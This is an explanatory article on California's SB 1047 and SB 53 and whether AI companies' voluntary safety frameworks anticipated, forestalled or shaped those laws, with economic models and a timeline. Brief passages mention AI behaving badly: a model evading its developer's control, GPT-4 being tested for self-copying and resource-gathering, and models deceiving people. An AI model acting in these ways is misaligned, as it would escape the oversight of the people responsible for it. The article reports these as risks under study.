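# California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and the company safety frameworks they drew on

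## The safety frameworks, the two bills and the question of who led

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it tests for, limits and makes decisions about catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Leading developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023, before any California law required them. The state's Legislature later passed two bills to require them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to large AI companies, several of which already had such frameworks.

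SB 53 defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists three routes to such an incident. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Companies word their own definitions differently but cover much the same dangers.

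### How a framework works

Under most frameworks, if a model reaches some level of dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further.

The safety framework of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a threshold for biological weapons risk called "High". OpenAI defined it in 2025 as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, meaning that the model makes a known way of hurting people easier. The company tests whether a new model has crossed this threshold before release, and a model that has may go out only once adequate protections are working. The test results are often unclear. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review by an international group of researchers, described how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all found within a few months that their tests could not rule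 out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three treated that doubt as reason enough to act, and reported tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring of use.

The company itself picks the threshold, designs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Frameworks usually include internal checks on these decisions, such as a named official in charge or a schedule for revisions. Applying a framework is still harder than writing one. In a July 2024 letter to a legislative committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and that its first use on a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities".

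Three of these documents matter most for the California story.

- Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, has the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version in force when Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed itself not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.
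- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, biological and chemical capability among them, and attaches safeguards to two thresholds, High and Critical.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework, under which it likewise tests each generation of models and raises its protections when one crosses a threshold.

Smaller firms have safety frameworks too. Anthropic's letter also mentioned a policy at the start-up Magic and a pledge by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

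All of these texts have changed, so any comparison of a framework with a bill depends on which version was in force at the time. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

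### The two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. He introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol". The bill, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined this as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing risk. SB 53 uses the same five words to define a "frontier AI framework", so the two terms describe the same kind of document. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and a shutdown capability, banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and created a new state board. The Senate first passed the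 bill 32–1, and Wiener's office announced a 29–9 vote when the amended version went to the governor.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. But he did not object to compulsory safety plans as such. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

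He then convened a group of experts to work out what a better law would look like. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their report of June 2025 recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with more disclosure by companies and some means of checking it. (Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar is to join the company as its chief global affairs officer. The move came well after the group had finished, but readers weighing the company's influence on the law should know of it.)

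SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Wiener's second attempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor." It keeps 10^26 operations as the threshold that defines a frontier model. Its main requirement is that large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, publish a framework and comply with it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and directs reports of serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. It lets each company decide what its thresholds and safeguards should be.

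The Senate passed an early version 37–0, and the Assembly passed the final one 45–7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047. In the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor did more than sign the bill. New York and Illinois now have frontier safety laws too. In 2026 Wiener and the legislators behind those laws asked companies for an independently verified agreement to pace the development of stronger models, which no state had imposed. The appeal appeared in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

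### Supporters and opponents

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to draft it. Two groups sponsored both bills: Encode, a youth-led advocacy organisation formerly called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power and presented SB 1047 as a way to hold large technology firms accountable. The third sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk. The third sponsor of SB 53 was the Secure AI Project, a policy group with similar concerns.

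The companies disagreed over the two bills. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should make rules with consequences for national security, though it supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent letters of concern. In July 2024, Anthropic declined to support the bill without amendments. Later that summer, after legislators had accepted many of its proposals, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain, and it stopped short of endorsing the bill. Anthropic did endorse SB 53. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes Anthropic as the only major developer to support that bill openly, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it.

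Much of the public opposition came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry groups TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) all opposed SB 1047. By September 2025 the state chamber, TechNet and CCIA had softened to "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress stayed opposed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these groups, but not OpenAI, Meta or Google, among SB 53's registered opponents. The evidence that the three companies themselves lobbied against the bill is therefore Tran's account.

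### What the Legislature found, and what it left open

Supporters of SB 1047 cited companies' voluntary safety commitments to argue that the bill would be easy to comply with, while opponents cited them to argue against it. In August 2024 Wiener said the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing", in a statement quoted by Payment Expert (2024). Committee staff had made the same point in June, writing in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". A coalition letter from CCIA (2024) cited the voluntary commitments that many of its members had made at the White House as part of the case for a national approach instead of a Californian one.

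By 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's side had written its version into the statute. Section 1(l) of SB 53 is a finding, a formal statement of the facts on which the Legislature based the law. It says the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the creation, use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. It adds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and concludes that reporting must become mandatory. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Wiener's office, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

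The finding is good evidence that the frameworks existed and that legislators knew about them. It is weaker evidence of how well they worked, since legislators who write a contested bill gain from describing its duties as things that respectable firms already do. The complaint about uneven reporting has support from inside the industry. A year earlier, Anthropic had told Newsom that some companies still had no such policy, that others had vague ones, and that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its own. Tran named xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, as a firm criticized for opaque safety testing.

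The first question is why the companies acted before a law required them to. The finding that they acted "voluntarily" means only that no statute compelled them, and it doesn't establish their motives. They may have expected a law and prepared for it, or hoped to make one look unnecessary, or wanted to supply the wording if it came anyway. They may also have had reasons that would have applied even if no law was expected, such as their own beliefs about the danger or the views of staff and customers.

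The second question is what the law added to companies' voluntary practices. SB 53's sponsors described its requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic argued in its letter supporting the bill that without a legal duty, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. On that view, the law is valuable because it keeps those practices in place, even if companies were already following them when it was signed. A legal duty can also apply to companies that never adopted the practices, and it can carry penalties for broken promises.

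Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits. Theories of self-regulation suggest what to look for, because a firm that wants to head off a law should behave differently from one that is preparing for it, but they cannot establish a particular company's motive. Dates are firmer evidence. A framework published before a bill was introduced cannot be a response to that bill's text, though the company may well have foreseen some kind of legislation. Comparing the statutes closely with the frameworks shows what legislators kept and what they added, but it is less useful for tracing influence, since two similar passages may have a common source.

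Letters and speeches record the reasons people gave at the time to audiences they were trying to persuade. Revisions that companies made to their frameworks after September 2025 may show whether a legal duty strengthened the frameworks, kept them from changing or made the companies more cautious, but new models and incidents also gave companies reason to revise in the same months. The law's first year in force is the most direct test of whether it has any effect. Much of that record is not public, because incident reports to OES are exempt from California's public records law and the agency's first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027.

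## What each explanation predicts about firms that expect a law

Economists and legal scholars have long studied why firms take on duties that no law imposes, mostly in fields such as pollution control, banking and employment. Their work helps distinguish the four possible motives for the voluntary frameworks. Companies may have been preparing early for a law they expected (anticipatory compliance), trying to make a law less likely to pass (forestalling), giving legislators a model to copy in place of something stricter (template-setting), or acting for reasons unrelated to a law (independent adoption).

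### When acting early pays

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to publish a safety framework while legislators discuss a bill. Let p be the firm's estimate of the chance that a law will pass, and let K be what that law would cost the firm. Both may depend on what the firm does, so p0 and K0 are the values if it doesn't publish a framework, and p1 and K1 are the values if it does. The framework costs c, net of any benefit it would bring without a law.

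A firm that does nothing faces an expected cost of p0·K0. A firm that adopts faces c + p1·K1. It therefore adopts if

c < p0·K0 − p1·K1

The right-hand side is the most a firm would pay to improve its legal prospects. The numbers in the table below are invented. They start from an even chance (p0 = 0.5) of a law that would cost the firm 100, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 50.

| Invented case | p1 | K1 | Expected cost of the law after adopting | Gain, before paying c |
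|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Anticipatory compliance | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Template-setting | 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 36 |
| Independent adoption | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

A firm trying to forestall a law gains because the law becomes less likely, and a firm preparing for one gains because the law becomes cheaper to obey. Template-setting makes the law more likely, a loss of 20 for the firm, but also makes it enough milder to leave the firm with a net gain of 36. Independent adoption does not affect the law, so the firm adopts only if c is below zero, meaning that the framework's other benefits exceed its cost.

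The ranking of these gains depends entirely on the numbers used, and isn't evidence of which motive is common. Template-setting is also risky. If the firm's example raised the chance of a law to 0.7 but legislators ignored its wording, so that K fell only to 80, the expected cost would be 56, and the firm would have been better off doing nothing.

### Making a law less likely

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) formally models how firms can prevent a law by behaving better. The model is adapted from the economics of market entry, where an established firm tries to keep a rival out. Here the potential entrant is the public, which has to spend time and money on organising and lobbying to get a law. If firms restrain themselves, the public has less to gain from a campaign and may not run one. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a law would be worth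 15 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 10. If firms voluntarily provide 6 of the 15, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost.

The argument holds only if campaigning for a law takes a lot of money and effort. A voluntary measure will do less to deter advocates who already have staff, a willing legislator and a draft bill, because they have already spent much of that money and effort. A firm trying to forestall a law should therefore act early, before its opponents have organised.

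A firm that wants to forestall a law should also do no more than it has to. Suijs and Wielhouwer, in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled firms that could disclose more to avoid stricter disclosure rules, and found that the extra disclosure was mostly "just sufficient to deter regulation". In many of their cases, the firms could deter regulation only if some disclosed more than others. That invites free-riding, because a lower chance of a law benefits every firm in the industry, including those that did nothing. Such a firm therefore has good reason to recruit its competitors, for instance through a trade association or a joint pledge.

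Firms can also forestall a law by bargaining with a legislator. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, described legislators who threaten firms with an adverse law unless they change their conduct, and implicitly promise to drop it if they do. The threat can be explicit, implicit or merely anticipated. Its credibility depends on such things as the legislator's prior commitments, reputation and strength of feeling. If the frameworks came from such a bargain, there should be a legislator who made demands and relented when firms met them. A legislator who pursues the law whatever firms do offers no such bargain, though a firm might still hope to sway other legislators or the governor.

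Firms that have succeeded in stopping a law have less reason to keep their promises. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. They found that the threat of legislation (the "shadow" in the title) made firms willing to regulate themselves, but that the threat was weak by the time the firms had pre-empted the law and were carrying out their agreements. Differences in market incentives explained why one sector then performed better than the other.

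The adoption condition gives the same result. When a bill has failed and no similar one is likely to follow, p0 is close to zero. The prospect of a law then gives the firm almost no reason to keep its measure, so the firm keeps it only if its other benefits at least cover its cost. But Newsom promised further work on the subject when he vetoed SB 1047, so companies could reasonably expect another attempt. Keeping a framework through the following year therefore doesn't show that a company was acting on its beliefs.

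Lobbying may show more clearly that a firm is trying to forestall a law. *Contract design in the shadow of regulation* (2019), an article in the Nebraska Law Review, examines why companies offer good contract terms that their customers never read. It proposes that the terms are meant to impress policymakers, based on evidence from lobbying over a federal rule on bank overdrafts. Companies could point to their better terms as a sign that the existing rules already served consumers, and a small minority of good terms can have an outsized effect on such a debate. By analogy, an AI company trying to forestall a bill would cite its own framework as a reason to reject the bill, and its trade association would cite the best framework in the industry.

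Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the market-entry model, argued in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that the effect depends on who acts. When a whole industry acts together, it may convince politicians that the worst problems are solved. When one firm acts alone, it shows them that the measure is feasible and costs less than they had feared, so they could require it of other firms. Lyon's example was DuPont, which volunteered to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many observers credited this decision with bringing about a stricter treaty, and DuPont, the leader in substitutes, gained most from that treaty. A single early framework is therefore weaker evidence that firms were trying to forestall a law than a coordinated set of frameworks.

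### Preparing for a law

A firm that is only preparing for a law does not need to change anyone's mind, so p, the chance that the law passes, stays the same. The firm gains if starting early is cheaper on average than starting late, which means c < p·(K0 − K1). In the invented case, an early start saves 20 if the law passes. That is worth 10 on average when p is 0.5 and 18 when p is 0.9, so this motive should grow stronger as a bill advances.

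*Follow the Pipeline*, a study of American federal rulemaking since 1995, found that firms reacted substantially to proposed rules before agencies had made them final, even though agencies finalised only two-thirds of the 41,000 proposals and took two years on average to do it. A new state bill may be much less likely to become law than a proposed federal rule is to be finalised, so the finding supports the general idea that firms comply early more than it supports any particular date for when they start.

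A firm that expects a law has to guess what the law will require. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modelled firms that act before a regulator has settled its requirements. These firms waste money if they do too much and pay again to retrofit if they do too little. A firm in this position would probably follow the drafts closely and copy a bill's requirements, including those it would not have chosen. Before a draft exists, it can prepare only in general ways, perhaps by appointing staff and writing down procedures that are easy to change.

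### Shaping what the law requires

A firm that sets a template wants the law to follow its own practice. In *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) modelled two firms whose products differ in quality when a government is about to set a minimum standard. If the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level first, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society ends up worse off. They warned against long delays between a decision to regulate and the rules that follow. A legislature under pressure from lobbyists differs from the regulator in this model, but it also has to decide how to treat investments that firms have already made.

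Kotowski and his co-authors found a related problem when one firm is large relative to its market. The firm may deliberately do less than it should before the regulator decides, because if later changes would be expensive, the regulator may conclude that a strict requirement is no longer worth imposing. In a market of many small firms, no single firm has that influence. Few companies develop frontier models, so their early choices could considerably influence legislators.

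Both models suggest that a firm whose framework serves as the template for a law will make that framework less demanding than it could manage. Lyon's article in Regulation suggests the opposite, since a firm with low costs may want a demanding law that hurts its competitors. In that case, K1 in the adoption condition is negative because the law brings the firm a net benefit.

In the invented template case, K1 is 20, so the firm would still prefer no law. It should accept the mild law as an alternative to a harsh one, but it has little reason to campaign for it. If K1 were below zero, the firm would want the law to pass. A company's open support for a bill therefore suggests that it expected to benefit from the bill, believed in it, or had offered its support in return for amendments.

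### How company practice can become law without a plan

Similar wording in a framework and a statute does not necessarily show template-setting, because it can arise without anyone intending it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how with her theory of legal endogeneity, which holds that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied how American judges came to understand compliance with employment discrimination law. Employers had set up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. People inside the organisations came to treat these as signs of compliance, and in time judges' ideas of compliance reflected them too. But an employer can have the right procedures and still discriminate. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later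 book, says this helps explain why civil rights laws may do little to reduce inequality at work, although management's influence on the law is not always harmful.

AI companies published frameworks before the Legislature required them, whereas the employers Edelman studied were responding to an existing law and influenced judges afterwards. Applying the theory to legislators therefore extends it, but the extension is plausible because committee staff who need to define a good safety plan will look at existing plans, whatever the companies had in mind when they wrote them. SB 53 also requires companies to comply with their frameworks, which is more than Edelman's judges required when they took a policy as a sign of compliance. But the companies still write the content, so regulators could come to treat a well-written document as proof of safe conduct.

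### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts. These predictions are tendencies, so a single mismatch would not rule an explanation out.

| Evidence | Anticipatory compliance | Forestalling | Template-setting | Independent adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a bill or clear signal; more firms adopt as passage nears | Once a law is a real threat, but before its supporters have organised | Before legislators settle the text, perhaps before any bill | Follows new model capabilities, incidents or customer demands |
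| Wording | Framework follows the bill, including unwelcome parts | Prominent promises, only as strong as needed | Bill follows the framework and leaves choices to the firm | Firm's own terms, with costly promises no bill requires |
| Lobbying | Asks for clear duties and time to meet them | Cites frameworks as a reason for no law | Offers text; accepts its own practice and resists more | No fixed position; may support duties beyond its own practice |
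| Stated reasons | Readiness for coming rules | Industry can manage the risk itself | Existing practice is a workable basis for law | Danger, staff, customers or reputation |
| Conduct if a law fails | Stops preparing, unless another bill is likely | Relaxes once the threat has gone | Keeps the framework for the next drafters | Carries on much as before |
| Conduct if a law passes | Makes small changes, on time | Does the minimum; may seek repeal or a federal override | Changes little and opposes additions | Keeps promises that go beyond the law |

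Some rows deserve more weight than others. The reasons a company states publicly are weak evidence, because a company with any of these motives would like the public to think it cares about safety. A reason that embarrasses the company, or one that it gives privately, is stronger evidence. Sacrifices the company makes for safety after the threat of a law has gone are better evidence still, though with AI it may be hard to find a period when no government was considering a law.

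Lyon observed that industries tend to regulate themselves when the threat of a law is strong, while government-sponsored voluntary programmes in the United States tend to appear when there is no such threat, because political resistance has made mandatory rules impossible. A pledge that companies make at a government's invitation may therefore be weaker evidence that they fear a law than a code they organise themselves.

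### Shared predictions and mixed motives

Forestalling and template-setting are hard to tell apart while a strict bill is pending, because in both cases a company publishes a framework early and opposes the bill. A milder bill that requires little more than the framework should distinguish them, since a forestalling company would still oppose it while a template-setting company would accept it.

After a law passes, template-setting is harder to distinguish from anticipatory compliance, since in either case the company has few changes to make. The order of the drafts helps to separate them. If a phrase appeared in the bill first, the company probably followed the legislators, and if it appeared in the framework first, the legislators may have followed the company. But a company that complies early can also influence the law unintentionally. Kotowski and colleagues gave the example of banks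 that give up an activity because they expect a ban, which makes the regulator more likely to ban it.

Template-setting is harder to distinguish from independent adoption. If a company wrote its framework purely out of concern about its models and legislators later copied it, the dates and wording might be the same as if the company had planned it. Promises that were very burdensome to the company and that no legislator was asking for would be evidence of independent adoption. The company's support for legal duties stricter than its own practice would be too, unless those duties mainly burdened its competitors.

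One company can also have several of these motives. Innes and Sam (2008) listed motives for voluntary pollution cuts that included deterring lobbyists, burdening rivals with tighter standards, avoiding liability and boycotts, and attracting fewer inspections. In an AI company, researchers might want a framework because they fear what the models could do, while the policy team supports the same document because it will be useful in lobbying Sacramento. A document written for safety reasons can also become a lobbying tool once a bill appears.

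The adoption condition shows why it may be impossible to name a single decisive motive. Suppose a framework costs 25. In the invented cases, forestalling alone is worth 20 and preparation alone is worth 10, so neither would justify adopting it. If the framework both lowers the chance of a law to 0.3 and cuts the law's cost to 80, the expected cost falls from 50 to 24. The gain is 26, so the firm adopts the framework, but only because both reasons apply. Now suppose the framework also brings 20 in goodwill from staff and customers, so that c is only 5. Either forestalling or preparation would then be enough by itself, so removing one of them would not change the firm's decision.

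## The dates: which frameworks came before which bills

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks before SB 1047 existed, and Google DeepMind published one while the bill was in the Senate. Most of the other companies that now have frameworks published them after Newsom's veto, when Wiener's new bill, SB 53, did not yet require them. The table lists company and government actions side by side.

| Date | Companies | Governments and legislators |
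|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments | The White House promises an executive order and legislation |
| September 13, 2023 | | Wiener unveils SB 294, an outline bill |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| October 26–27, 2023 | OpenAI says it is writing a framework; six companies publish safety policies | The UK recommends "responsible capability scaling" |
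| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) | |
| February 7, 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | California's Senate passes SB 1047 |
| August 28–29, 2024 | | The Assembly and then the Senate pass the final SB 1047 |
| September 29, 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
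| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic's revised policy takes effect | |
| January 7, 2025 | | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| February 10–11, 2025 | Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks | Paris AI summit |
| March 2025 | Twelve companies have frameworks, one of them a draft | |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework | |
| July 8, 2025 | | Wiener adds the framework requirement to SB 53 |
| July 10, 2025 | | The EU publishes its Code of Practice |
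| September 12–13, 2025 | | The Legislature passes SB 53 |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind revises its framework | |
| September 29, 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 1, 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |

### Before SB 1047

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. These promises fell short of a framework because they included no danger thresholds and no commitment to hold a model back. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also announced that the administration was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation, so all seven companies knew from then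 on that regulation was possible.

Wiener took his first step less than eight weeks later with SB 294, an "intent bill", which is an outline that legislators publish to draw comments before they fill in the legal text. According to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the bill would have required companies at the frontier to tell the state which risks they tested for, how they would improve the tests, what they would do if warning signs appeared, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities. A reviewing body would have assessed these plans and carried out audits. The press release called the practice "responsible scaling". The plans closely resembled safety frameworks, which no company had yet published.

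Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy six days later. The similar names have a common source in the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Wiener's office had consulted ARC, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the bill in the press release. Anthropic credited ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, which is now a separate organisation called METR, with originating the approach that inspired its policy. The idea behind both the first framework and California's first outline bill therefore came largely from ARC.

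The six-day gap is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and its board had to approve it, so they can't have written it in response to the published outline. But Wiener said he had consulted industry experts before releasing SB 294, and Anthropic may have known about the bill in advance. ARC could also have passed ideas between Wiener and Anthropic.

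The British government asked for something similar that autumn, ahead of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In September its technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and six did so on October 27. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes the government's own guidance, which recommended that companies decide in advance which risks to monitor and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work. According to the guidance, several firms were already doing this. Anthropic said in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it had published its policy partly because it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one.

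In its reply, OpenAI announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It said it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model's abilities can jump without any increase in its size (OpenAI, 2023). Its head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, described the work to a United States Senate forum on December 6 (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023). OpenAI published the first version of the framework on December 18 (OpenAI, 2023), seven weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

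The same reply to the British government contains some of the best dated evidence for independent adoption. OpenAI ran a joint safety board with Microsoft that had to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability level, and the first model it reviewed was GPT-4. ARC also tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether they could copy themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at it. This was months before the White House commitments, which shows that OpenAI had its own reasons to test a powerful model before release. It is weaker evidence about why the company later published its rules, because publication was what governments were requesting.

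### While SB 1047 was pending

Few new frameworks appeared while SB 1047 was pending, although companies preparing for it had more reason to act as it advanced. They also had plenty of text to work from, since the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024. Of the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues later counted, more than half announced their frameworks in 2025, so at most five did so in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the bill was introduced, so at most three of the 12 could have published their first framework while it was pending.

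Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, a hundred days after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The announcement suggests that the framework was more a response to the international summits, though the timing is also consistent with early preparation for the bill. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says that the framework followed the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term, and that the company aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. Four days later, Google and 15 other companies publicly pledged to meet almost the same deadline.

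They made that pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. It went well beyond the White House promises. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. It set no penalty for missing that date, and it let companies change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

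California's Senate passed SB 1047 that night, according to a statement by Economic Security California Action (2024). The pledge was already public, so it cannot have been a reaction to the vote. It may have been a reaction to the bill, which had been in print for more than three months, but the British government had been pressing for frameworks since before SB 1047 existed.

Some of the same people were involved in both efforts. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, as saying the Seoul pledge "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Hendrycks also directed the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm was a sponsor of SB 1047. Cuéllar, who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, praised the pledge in the same release. Some supporters of the voluntary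 pledge evidently saw it as a step towards a law, so it is hard to treat it as simply an industry scheme to avoid one.

### The year between the veto and SB 53

If companies had adopted frameworks mainly to stop SB 1047, they had less reason to keep them after the veto. Whether they kept them over the following year is an imperfect test of their motives, because Newsom had promised further work on the subject. On the day of the veto, he also ordered state agencies to expand their work on catastrophic risks, according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

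Frameworks spread well before SB 53 required them. Bengio and colleagues' figure of at least 12 dates from November 2025, two months after Newsom signed the bill, but the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already listed 12. SB 53 was then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the framework requirement in July, after the governor's working group had reported, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* presents the bill as putting that group's recommendations into law. At least seven companies had therefore announced frameworks more than three months before any version of SB 53 required one.

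METR's December 2025 edition still included twelve companies, although since the previous edition Wiener had rewritten the bill, the Assembly had passed it (59–7 according to the Legislature's history of SB 53, 45–7 according to the Senate's floor analysis) and Newsom had signed it. The unchanged count doesn't show that the law was irrelevant, because SB 53's detailed duties fall on a small number of large developers, and the best-known of them had already published frameworks. A count of companies also misses any changes to the frameworks themselves.

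Not every company that signed at Seoul kept its promise to publish a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that ten of the original 16 eventually did. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu AI had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies joined the pledge after the summit, and two of them had not published a framework either.

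xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It said it would produce a revised version within three months, missed that date in May 2025, and published a final framework in August. By then SB 53 did contain the framework requirement, so the final version fits anticipatory compliance better than the draft does. It might equally have been a late response to Seoul.

Some companies also published frameworks that fell short of the pledge. The Seoul text calls for capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. In METR's December comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had such thresholds (all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia) and eight had such conditions (all but those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI). A firm might well publish a framework like this mainly to meet a deadline, or because its models are far from the frontier.

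Google's conduct was mixed. On February 4, 2025, a week before the Paris summit, it published an updated framework with new measures against models that might deceive people, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. In late March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an experimental version. It did not publish the model card, which reports safety results, until mid-April, and critics found the first version short on detail. The Seoul companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but set no deadline, so Google could claim to have kept the promise even though it released the model weeks before the safety results.

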